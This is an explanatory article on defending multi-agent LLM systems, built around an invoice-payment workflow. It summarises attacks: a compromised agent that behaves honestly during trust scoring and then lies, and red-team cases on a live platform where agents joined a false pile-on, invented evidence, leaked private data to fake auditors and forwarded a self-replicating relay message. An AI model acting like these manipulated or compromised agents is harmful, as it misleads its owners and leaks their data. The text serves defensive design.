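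Each defence also has a drawback. Adding agents means more model calls in every round. Abedini and colleagues found that going from four agents to eight generally reduced the attacker's success but didn't eliminate the attacker's advantage at the hub. More stubborn agents are harder to mislead but also harder to correct, so an honest reviewer that has misread an invoice will keep pulling the group towards its mistake. In the experiments, instructing honest agents to be more persuasive gave the most consistent gains, and combining this with stubbornness gave the strongest results. The smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, stayed highly vulnerable under every instruction.

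To identify which agents deserve less attention, Abedini and colleagues propose scoring each agent on questions whose answers the system's owner already knows. Their defence attaches the score to the agent's messages and instructs the agents that read them to follow high-scoring agents rather than the majority. In the "warm-up" version, the owner sets the scores from ten test questions and then freezes them. An agent that gets 80% right receives a score of 0.8², or 0.64. In the "sparse" version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The third version combines the two.

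The adaptive attacker in the table below knows when the warm-up is happening, answers correctly until it ends, and then lies. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over the three positions.

| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
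| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The warm-up version works well for every model against a naive attacker, but it is much worse than no defence against the adaptive one. This is because the honest agents are told to follow high-scoring agents, and the attacker has earned a high score. The combined version repairs most of the damage, but for three of the five models the attacker still does better than it did against no defence. Abedini and colleagues conclude that continuous updates eventually catch such an attacker, which is more optimistic than these figures justify.

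The invoice company could test its reviewers on old invoices, but a compromised reviewer could judge all of those correctly and lie only about one supplier. Abedini and colleagues leave attacks on specific decisions to future work.

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to persuade, rather than only instructing it to be stubborn. In debates on exam questions with three honest agents, the attacker reduced their accuracy from 69% to 25%, although it ran on a smaller model than they did. A monitor that read the transcripts identified the attacker in 13% of debates. Three existing defences, which filter or discount messages, raised accuracy to only 32–46%.

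Training the honest agents on examples of the attack did work, restoring accuracy to 69%. The same training protected them against a persuader from earlier research. But the researchers didn't retrain their attacker against the improved agents, and the trust scores show how much difference an adaptive attacker can make.

### From messages to a shared record

The Friedkin-Johnsen formula describes agents that message each other over repeated rounds. How well it applies to a shared record depends on the kind of record.

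A group chat is close to the fully connected case, since every agent sees every message. But the formula assigns weight to agents, and an agent reading a chat may instead give every message equal weight. Suppose the readers do this, and the compromised reviewer posts four messages for every one from each of the others. The attacker then gets half of each reader's weight instead of a fifth, and the honest reviewers settle at 0.67 instead of 0.44. Limiting how often an agent may post would therefore reduce its influence, and would also lower the company's bill.

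A field that holds a single value is more like the hub. When the Payer reads `bank_account`, it sees one number and no alternatives, so whoever wrote that number is the only influence on which account it uses. An attacker also needs to write the number only once, whereas an attacker in a discussion has to keep arguing.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured how often an agent repeats a false claim that nothing else in the record contradicts. Teams of six agents wrote claims to a shared store, and another agent then answered questions using only that store. It repeated an uncontested false claim 97% to 99% of the time across all four models tested, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 5.

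Designers also can't count on agents to ignore entries that aren't meant for them. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents shared a scratch store but weren't told it was shared. When a listing showed an agent that another agent had left an entry, the agent went on to read it in 98% of runs.

Agents that share records also don't act in the neat rounds that the formula assumes. In the fixed-order invoice workflow, each agent acts once and sees what earlier agents wrote. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested 13 models in a similar setting, where agents choose among options in sequence as recommendations accumulate. Early recommendations can start a cascade, as its title indicates. An attacker in such a system may gain more from writing early than from writing often.

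### A test on a live platform

All of these experiments used small groups or simulations. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. They had been interacting for weeks and could post in a public forum, send private messages, trade goods and vote on one another's contributions.

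The pile-on is the clearest case of a group adopting a false conclusion. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the accusing agent wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". When one agent called the thread a "vibes-based witch hunt", its comment received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, so nothing in the forum linked it to the accusation.

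In another test, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many agents checked the story with these supposed colleagues, all controlled by the attacker, and complied once they confirmed it. One agent handed over summaries of its private conversations with five other agents. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions.

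The other two attacks used persuasion to extract private data, so the deceived agents also acted as confused deputies. In the relay, an agent received a message, presented as a game, with instructions to send back its owner's wallet data and pass the instructions on to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense.

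In the proxy chain, the attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy". The first agent turned this short instruction into a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The second agent had no way to tell that the request originated with the attacker.

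Some agents resisted. One refused the false auditors, saying "a chorus is not a credential". Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Nobody had instructed them to do this. The result is encouraging, but the manifesto spread the same way as the false accusation, through a popular post that other agents read and repeated. An attacker could promote a bad norm this way just as easily.

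Microsoft Research presents these as case studies without success rates, so they show that the attacks are possible on a realistic platform but not how often they would work. It recommends, among other things, limiting how many times a message can be passed on and checking that apparent corroborators are independent.

### When does voting help?

Voting seems a natural defence, since one compromised agent has only one vote. Suppose each honest reviewer approves 20% of fake invoices, independently of the others, and a compromised reviewer approves all of them. The table shows how many fakes get through.

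| Reviewers | Votes needed to approve | None compromised | One compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 36% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8% | 4% |

When one of three reviewers is compromised, a majority vote is much better than relying on that reviewer alone, but worse than relying on a single honest reviewer. Requiring all three to approve an invoice is much safer. This lets a compromised reviewer block genuine invoices, which is tolerable when the company can pass a blocked invoice to a person but can't recall a payment.

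These numbers depend on independence, which language models mostly lack. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth can be estimated as

*k*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.391 on the main dataset, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

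The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of that shortfall. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The test used sentences on which people often disagree, so the figures may not apply to invoices. But choosing models from different companies evidently doesn't make their errors independent.

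A common source of evidence is a worse problem than similar training. Suppose each honest reviewer has a 90% chance of approving a convincing forged invoice. A majority of three will approve it 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%, so adding reviewers makes the wrong decision more likely. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general case. If voters share some influence, such as a common document, then as their number grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that this influence makes a typical voter more likely to be wrong than right.

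In the invoice theft, a second Reviewer that also read the shared record would probably approve for the same reasons as the first.

Counting supporting sources has a similar weakness when the sources copy one another. Li, Wang and colleagues tested rules for deciding which claims to admit to a shared memory. With agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a voting rule that counted cited sources admitted every false claim, because the copies supported these claims and no evidence available to the rule contradicted them. A stricter rule, which merged near-duplicates and required two separate sources, admitted 12% to 31% of false claims across the four models but only 5% to 13% of true ones. It rejected most claims but was poor at telling true from false.

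### Making a second reviewer count

Letting the reviewers talk before they vote makes them less independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that, in 98 of 108 runs, groups of agents ended up with a narrower range of views than the same agents working alone. Even the agents working alone lost 44% of their initial variation. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that three rounds of debate added little accuracy to an initial vote and made unanimous agreement on a wrong answer more common.

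Discussion can also cause agents to lose critical facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents running on GPT-4.1 each received part of a news article and discussed it, while one malicious agent among them supplied misinformation. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs. After three rounds, the discussion retained 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% when no malicious agent took part. Yet GPT-4.1 identified all of the misinformation when given the whole article. One reviewer with the original document may therefore be more useful than several who have only one another's summaries.

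*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) proposes a defence that also checks claims against external sources, in addition to using trust scores and isolating unreliable agents. In a system of six agents, it reduced the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Each false claim led to an average of 1.08 further ones without the defence, enough to keep the errors spreading, and 0.81 with it, so the errors died out.

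For the invoice company, how much a second reviewer helps depends on how the first might fail. If a hostile web page has misled the first Reviewer through `supplier_notes`, a second one that never reads those notes could catch the mistake. If the account number is false, the second reviewer needs the list of confirmed accounts or the result of a call to a phone number already on file.

In either case, the two reviewers should decide separately. Each can write its verdict to a field the other can't read, and the orchestration layer can compare the verdicts once both are in. This also takes less compute than a debate, because each reviewer runs only once.

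## What should be checked each time the shared state changes?

The orchestration layer merges every write into the record, so it can also examine each write before accepting it. Suppose the record is in state *s* and agent *a* proposes an update *u*. The orchestration layer works out *s*′, the state that would result, and accepts it only if four conditions hold:

- Every value in *u* has the right type.
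- Agent *a* owns every field that *u* changes.
- Every invariant holds in *s*′. An invariant is a condition that must be true of every version of the record, such as "the amount is above zero".
- The transition rules allow *a* to take the record from *s* to *s*′. A transition rule compares the old version, the new version and the writer. An example is "only the Reviewer may turn an empty approval into a yes".

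In pseudocode, with one extra line for the invoice workflow:

```
function submit(a, u):
    with the record locked:
        s = current state
        if a value in u has the wrong type:         REJECT
        if u changes a field that a does not own:   REJECT
        s' = merge(s, u)
        if supplier, account or amount changed:     empty the approval in s'
        if any invariant is false in s':            REJECT
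        if the rules forbid the step (s, a, s'):    REJECT
        save s', log the decision, ACCEPT
```

The lock prevents another write from changing the record between the check and the save. The name *a* has to come from the orchestration layer, which started the agent. If the code took the name from the update, a compromised Reader could sign as the Reviewer.

The type check catches accidents as well as attacks. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) analyses 944 problems reported by users and developers. It opens with a CrewAI bug in which a managing agent passed a structured dictionary to a tool whose schema expected plain text.

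### The induction argument

Checking each step is enough to protect the whole run. Write I(*s*) for "every invariant holds in state *s*". Then:

I(*s*₀) holds, because someone checked the starting state

if I(*s*ₙ) holds and the orchestration layer accepts the step to *s*ₙ₊₁, then I(*s*ₙ₊₁) holds

so I(*s*ₙ) holds for every *n*

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves a theorem of this form for a design in which agents propose changes and a central component, called the "meta-agent", accepts or declines them. The meta-agent decides by running an ordinary checklist of invariants. The proof does not depend on why an agent proposed a change, so it covers model errors, prompt injection and deliberate attacks.

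The argument assumes that nothing can change the record without passing the check. In LangGraph, updates from nodes, `Command` objects, operators' manual edits and restored checkpoints must therefore all go through `submit`. A new rule also needs a starting state that satisfies it, because the existing record may not. The same problem arises when a person overrides the check. Sterling allows people to commit changes that violate an invariant, but after such a change the argument no longer has a valid state to start from. It would be safer to record exceptions in a separate field, so that an invariant could read "the amount is at most 10,000, or a named manager has signed an exception".

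More importantly, a valid record can still be false about the world. In the original invoice theft, every value had the right type, each agent wrote only to its own fields, and the Reviewer really did approve the invoice. Sterling's theorem guarantees only that the system enforces the invariants it has, and explicitly does not cover invariants that fail to capture the real policy. Invariants also don't guarantee that any work gets done, since a system that rejected every update would never violate one.

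### The invoice rules

The company starts by fixing who may write each field and what it may contain.

| Field | Writer | Allowed content |
|---|---|---|
| `supplier_id` | Reader | a number in the supplier register |
| `bank_account` | Reader | a correctly formed account number |
| `amount` | Reader | a number above zero |
| `supplier_notes` | Researcher | short text |
| `approval` | Reviewer | empty, "no", or "yes" with a supplier, account and amount |
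| `next_step` | Coordinator | the name of one of the other agents |
| `payment_record` | Payer, through its payment tool | empty, "started", or the bank's confirmation |

All the fields except `next_step` may also be empty at the start. Two invariants apply to every version:

1. If `approval` is "yes", the supplier, account and amount stored in it match the current fields.
2. If `payment_record` isn't empty, `approval` is "yes".

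Three transition rules apply to every change:

1. A change to the supplier, account or amount empties `approval` in the same step.
2. `next_step` can change to the Payer only while `approval` is "yes".
3. Once `payment_record` is "started", nobody can change the invoice's other fields, and only the bank's confirmation can replace "started".

The Reviewer's model outputs only "yes" or "no". The orchestration layer adds the three values, copying them from the version it showed the Reviewer. If the Reader changes the account while the Reviewer's model is still running, the copied account no longer matches the current one, and the first invariant blocks the approval.

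The last check happens at the moment of payment. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the weakness it addresses, time-of-check to time-of-use, in which an attacker changes something after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. The payment tool's code therefore compares the supplier, account and amount in the Payer's request with those in the approval, and rejects the payment if any differ. In the same locked step, it sets `payment_record` to "started", which freezes the invoice. It contacts the bank only after this step, quoting the payment's unique number.

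### An account changed after approval

Suppose the supplier's real account ends in 2209. After the Reviewer has approved the invoice, a compromised Reader gets it back for the "final check" described earlier and swaps the account for one ending in 7731.

| Step | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reader enters 2209 and 4,200 euros | accepted | accepted |
| Reviewer approves | `approval` is "yes" | `approval` is "yes" for supplier 17, account 2209, 4,200 euros |
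| Coordinator returns the invoice to the Reader | accepted | accepted |
| Reader changes the account to 7731 | `approval` is still "yes" | `approval` becomes empty |
| Coordinator names the Payer | 4,200 euros go to 7731 | rejected, because there is no approval |

The ownership rule doesn't help here, because the Reader owns `bank_account`. The link between the approval and the account stops the payment.

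The thief could still get the money, because the Coordinator can send the invoice back to the Reviewer. The invoice now lists a known supplier, a plausible amount and the account 7731. If the Reviewer approves it, the new approval is valid and the money goes to the thief. The rules ensure that the Reviewer approved the account that receives the money, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

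For that, the company needs a third invariant: `bank_account` is either empty or on the list of accounts that a person has confirmed for this supplier. No agent may write to the list. The orchestration layer would reject 7731 as soon as the Reader proposed it, both here and in the original theft. The protection now depends on how well staff confirm accounts, and a new supplier's first invoice has to wait until a person confirms the account.

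Clearing the approval whenever the amount changes also lets a compromised Reader stop invoices from being paid by repeatedly changing the amount. The company could allow one correction after approval and send any further ones to a person.

### Stale reads

An agent can also write a valid value based on information that is no longer true. Suppose the Reviewer reads a harmless supplier note, the Researcher then adds a fraud warning, and the Reviewer writes "yes" without having seen the warning.

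S-Bus, Khan's software for coordinating agents, uses version numbers to detect writes based on outdated reads. It logs the version of each entry an agent fetches. When the agent tries to write, S-Bus locks the record and compares the logged versions with the current ones. If the entry the agent wants to write or any other entry it read has changed, S-Bus rejects the write, and the agent must read again and retry.

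Khan tested this with four agents designing a data pipeline together, each owning one component and reading all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 accepted writes relied on an outdated version of another agent's component, compared with none of 638 with it on. The agents recovered from the roughly 15 rejections per trial. In a separate test under heavy contention, the databases PostgreSQL and Redis prevented lost updates as effectively as S-Bus, so a company may be able to get this protection from a database it already has.

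S-Bus has several limits that matter for security:

- It sees only what an agent fetches through it. In Khan's main workload, this was 26% of the entries that influenced an agent at a given step, with the rest coming from the agent's conversation history. Keeping the log for a whole session helps, but Khan still puts the coverage of genuine reads below 70%.
- It doesn't detect contradictions in meaning. When several agents wrote to one shared text, S-Bus preserved all their contributions, and the result contradicted itself in every trial. When the last write simply won, 86% of the results did.
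- It assumes that agents are cooperative and don't forge their requests. Its commit procedure also gives an entry without an owner to the agent that writes to it, so a compromised Reader could claim `approval` before the Reviewer did. The invoice company's fixed table of owners avoids this.

Checking version numbers also blocks a lot of harmless work. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rechecking an agent's action just as it writes to the shared state. They used 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and changed the data just before the write. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as an updated audit field, did not affect it.

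A check that compared version numbers blocked 80% of the actions after a harmless change. A check that tested the conditions for the action, such as "validation has passed", blocked none of them. Neither let an unsafe write through in the main test. When the check and the write were separate steps and the state changed between them, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check.

But a check can test only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and all five got through.

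They also found that the model shouldn't report which version it read. When the check relied on the version number the model gave, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when the surrounding software kept the number. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 44% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. The invoice company's orchestration layer fills in the approved account itself for the same reason.

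In the invoice workflow, a rule that rejects an approval whenever `supplier_notes` has changed would send invoices back even for spelling corrections. But no simple condition can tell a fraud warning from a spelling correction in free text. The company could give the Researcher a separate yes/no field for fraud warnings and add a rule that clears the approval when that field is set to "yes".

### Parallel writes

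Suppose the company has a monthly budget of 10,000 euros and processes two invoices of 6,000 euros at the same time. Both runs start from the same record, in which nothing has been spent:

first payment alone: 0 + 6,000 = 6,000, within the budget

second payment alone: 0 + 6,000 = 6,000, within the budget

both together: 0 + 6,000 + 6,000 = 12,000, over the budget

Each update is valid against the state its agent read, but merging them produces an invalid state. Sterling gives a similar example, in which payments of $45,000 and $60,000 each fit a $100,000 budget but together exceed it, and uses the database term "write skew". The orchestration layer therefore has to test the invariant on the merged state. The `submit` function does this by handling one update at a time. It accepts the first payment, then tests the second against a record that includes the first and rejects the second.

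The merge rule can cause this check to miss overspending. If two runs each write "total spent: 6,000" and the last write wins, the merged record shows 6,000 and passes, although the runs are spending 12,000 euros between them. The record should hold a list of individual payments, and the code should calculate the total from that list.

The check can also run too late. In LangGraph, a node runs its tools before it returns its update, so the Payer could contact the bank before the orchestration layer merges that update. The payment tool has to reserve the money through `submit` first and pay only if the reservation succeeds.

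Handling updates in order also means that the first request to arrive gets the budget. A compromised agent could use it up with early requests, so the company may prefer to hold both invoices for a person to review when together they exceed the budget.

### Why the check belongs in code

The company could instead put the rules in each agent's prompt, or ask another model to judge every write. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compared these options with a check in code, using customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written procedures allowed some tasks and forbade others.

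| Where the rules are | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Code | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The second model blocked forbidden tasks as well as the code did, but it also blocked most of the allowed ones. A better model might block fewer allowed tasks. When Xiao and colleagues switched the agent to a weaker model, the rules in its prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while the code still blocked 98%.

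For a system under attack, the more important reason to run these checks in code is that a compromised agent can ignore its prompt, and text in the record can mislead an LLM judge just as it misleads the other agents. Persuasive text has no effect on code that compares two account numbers.

Where each check runs in the code also matters. A LangGraph reducer receives only one field's values, without the name of the node that wrote them, so it can reject a negative amount but can't check whether that node owns the field or compare an approval with an account. Those checks need code that can read the whole record and identify the writer.

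### Rules about the order of actions

A transition rule compares two versions of the record, but some policies, such as "check the customer's identity before opening any order", depend on a longer history. Three recent systems enforce policies of this kind on agents' tool calls.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which keeps a list of every call an agent has made. Developers write rules in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list and uses a solver, a program that tests logical formulas, to check whether the list still follows the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to propose another call. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the list follows the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it also follows them afterwards, which is the induction argument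 again.

One of their rules is close to the invoice problem. It says a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer insisted on a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

Agent-C prevented every rule violation in retail and airline tasks with five models. In the hostile retail scenarios, it reduced the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task from 29% to zero. Claude's success rate on ordinary retail tasks rose from 77% to 80%. The main drawback was that tasks took longer. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the average time for an ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

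ContrAgent, the code-based check in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, turns each rule into an automaton, a small machine whose current state summarises the relevant history. Each rule is a contract that separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. One example contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to 42 dollars, so ContrAgent blocks a 50-dollar refund even if it has been approved.

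The 98% in the table overstates its coverage. On 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the procedures, the contracts detected only about 75%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed runs almost entirely to missing contracts, because correcting how the system read the most influential event raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

In He, Desai and colleagues' *SOTERIA* (2026), the model first writes its plan as a small program with branches. A program verifier checks every branch against the rules before the agent calls any tool, and a separate monitor checks each call as it happens. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for another route in the plan. A plan can also cover obligations that a single-step check can't enforce, such as reading a file back after writing it.

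He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks and found no rule violations with Soteria. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 47% under the best alternative. On a set of long office tasks, however, no model exceeded 19%. On airline tasks, agents with verified plans but no monitor still broke a rule in 20% of tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 42% with Gemini 3 Flash. Soteria also made the airline tasks more expensive with Opus, at about 80 cents each compared with 32 to 34 cents without it.

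He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that Soteria enforced, so the scores of 100% mainly confirm that the monitor works and are little evidence that the rules were right. The gains in completed tasks are better evidence that enforcement needn't make agents less useful.

All three groups tested only single agents, and Xiao and colleagues list multi-agent systems as future work. The logic should carry over, but the checker would need one ordered history of every agent's actions. A monitor attached only to the Payer couldn't check whether the Reviewer had approved. An attacker who controlled one agent could also try to make its actions look like another's, a problem that doesn't arise with a single agent.

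### When a check fails

When a change fails a check, the system normally rejects it, leaves the record as it was, and gives the agent a short reason so it can try again. This works best for honest mistakes, and the number of attempts needs a limit. In Xiao and colleagues' healthcare tasks, the agent sometimes didn't retry after a rejection, which accounted for a fall in completed tasks from 90% to 83%.

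Some failed updates are too suspicious to retry. If the code around the Reader copies only three values into three fixed fields, an attempt to write `approval` means something is badly wrong. The orchestration layer should then quarantine the update where no other agent can read it and stop the Reader until someone has investigated.

Rolling back the shared state undoes bad writes that the checks missed, for instance because no rule yet covered them. But it can also restore an approval that someone has since withdrawn. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, deals with this by letting later revocations override any authority restored from a checkpoint. The revocation log that Cai and colleagues propose for subagents' memories could serve the same purpose for shared state.

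The remaining option is to ask a person when the rules can't settle the question, such as when a supplier really has changed banks. The person needs to see the actual payment, not an agent's description of it. In an attack called "Lies-in-the-Loop", the attacker manipulates the text of the approval request so that the person approves something other than what they think they are approving.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for an agent that operates a web browser. The browser reads the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit, and shows them on a card in its own interface, where the web page can't alter them. After the person approves, the browser checks the action again and cancels it if anything differs from what was approved. In 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this defence, depending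 on the model, and never with it. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the defence wrongly blocked none. However, a program played the part of the person, so the test doesn't show how carefully a busy employee would read the card.

The orchestration layer should log every response. Sterling's design writes exactly one entry for each decision, including the reason for every refusal, and never edits an entry. Repeated refusals of one agent's changes may be the first sign that an attacker controls that agent.

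### Who writes the rules?

The people who know the policy usually can't write the code. Sterling suggests listing every policy rule and every precondition for a step, and turning each into at least one invariant. An expert then follows one item from start to finish and asks, at each change, whether the rules would allow anything they shouldn't. At the invoice company, someone from finance would follow an invoice from the email to the bank statement.

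Language models can do much of the work of drafting rules. Kamath et al. had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the written policy, and an agent using them did as well on ordinary tasks as one using hand-written rules. Xiao et al. translate each drafted rule back into plain language so that a person can review it. He et al. needed a few hours per benchmark to produce between 24 and 41 rules and compare them with the policy clause by clause. When they later examined the results, they still found that some rules were missing or wrongly encoded. A company should expect similar errors and plan to revise its rules after real use.

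No agent in the workflow should be able to change the rules or the list of owners. Anyone who can edit them can authorise any payment, so the threat model should treat that access like permission to send money.

Rules that block too much legitimate work also create a security problem, because staff will start approving exceptions without reading them. Rules written in code can keep the false alarm rate low. When Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and 4.5% for the worst. At 1,000 invoices a month, those rates would mean fewer than 10 unnecessary reviews for each of the 19 models and 45 for the worst. The invoice company can estimate its own rate by running the rules on last year's invoices before it lets them block anything.

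## How can the system tell which state an attacker may have influenced?

When the Payer reads an account number ending in 7731, nothing in the record shows that the number came from a stranger's email. A rule can reject an account that isn't on a confirmed list, but there is no such list to check a supplier note against. The orchestration layer has to judge entries like that by where they came from.

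The provenance of a piece of state is the record of which agent wrote it and which sources that agent had read. For `bank_account`, it might be "written by the Reader, from an email that arrived at 9:14". The orchestration layer should compile this record because it starts each agent and builds its prompt. If agents listed their own sources, a compromised agent could leave out the malicious one.

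*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. A false entry in memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. Security depends on influence, so if an attacker's email influences a payment, the payment's provenance should include that email, even though it is no evidence that the receiving account is genuine.

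### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can protect the part of provenance that names the writer. The code around an agent holds a private key and uses it to sign a short digest of each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if someone has changed even one digit of an account number. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the key signed exactly this message.

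Signatures would have prevented the forgery in Microsoft's sample group chat, where each agent's code fills in the author's name, because an attacker couldn't sign as "Editor" without the Editor's key. They would also expose a signed field that someone had altered in the checkpoint database. But an old message still passes the signature check, so a signed approval has to include the invoice number, or an attacker could reuse last month's "yes". If a single orchestration layer starts every agent, it can already identify which one is writing, and signatures add little. They are more useful between organisations that run their own agents.

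A signature shows who wrote a message, but not whether the message is true or whether someone steered its writer. In the invoice theft, the Reader did write 7731, so its signature would have been valid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, warns that authentication "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness". A system should therefore not trust a message just because its signature is valid.

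### Integrity labels

Computer scientists were working on the problem of attackers steering software in the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model labels every piece of data and defines how labels combine as data moves through a program. Kenneth Biba's 1977 report for the MITRE Corporation dealt with integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted. The classical rule is that low-trust data must not drive high-trust actions.

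Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these ideas to agents. In the simplest version there are two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If an agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔, called the join, picks the less trusted of the two labels. An output is therefore never more trusted than its least trusted input. Code allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and every argument that needs to be trusted are labelled T.

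The first rule is crude because an analyst can't see which parts of a prompt went into a language model's output, as they could with the variables in an ordinary program. The model mixes its whole prompt together, so the only safe assumption at present, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

A shared record needs two additions. The orchestration layer has to store each label beside its field, so that the label is still there when another agent reads the value. The agent itself also needs a label, because a model with a backdoor can write a false value after reading only honest sources:

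label(field) = label(writer) ⊔ the labels of everything in the writer's context

Costa and colleagues also describe a more informative kind of label, the set of everyone who might have contributed to a value. The join is then the union of the sets. With these labels, an investigator could see that an approval depended on a particular website, whereas U shows only that something untrusted was involved.

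### Why every payment stops

Suppose the company has confirmed the supplier, account and amount on an invoice by other means, so all three fields are labelled T. The Researcher then reads a web page, which anyone could have written, and the Reviewer reads the Researcher's note:

label(`supplier_notes`) = U

label(`approval`) = T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

The Payer needs a trusted approval, so the code blocks the payment. It also blocks every other payment, including legitimate ones, because the Researcher looks up every supplier on the web. In the original workflow, the Coordinator reads the notes, so `next_step` becomes U, and the label spreads to every other agent because they all read `next_step`. An agent that keeps its conversation from one invoice to the next also keeps the U.

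*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Once all the data has the same label, the labels no longer help decide what to allow.

Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. With no attack present, a basic agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them. Many of these tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions. Once the agent had read the file, its context was untrusted, so it could no longer schedule a payment.

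### Four ways to limit the spread

The simplest remedy is to label each field separately instead of giving a whole email or record one label. For example, the text of an email is untrusted, but the sender's address can be T if the mail server has authenticated it. This helps only if the next agent's prompt leaves out the untrusted fields. If the company kept `supplier_notes` from the Reviewer, the approval would stay T, but the Reviewer would never see a fraud warning in those notes.

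A separated reader, which is a second model with no tools, preserves some of that information by reading the untrusted text and returning only a value of a fixed type. For example, it could answer yes or no to whether the Researcher's notes contain a fraud warning. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no value through a choice from a short list to free text. A yes/no answer carries one bit, so an attacker who controls the web page can at most flip it. This could hide a warning but could not tell the Reviewer to approve everything, so a policy might accept the answer despite its source.

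Using a fixed type loses detail and protects only against instructions. An account number has a fixed type too, and it is all the thief in the invoice example needs to send.

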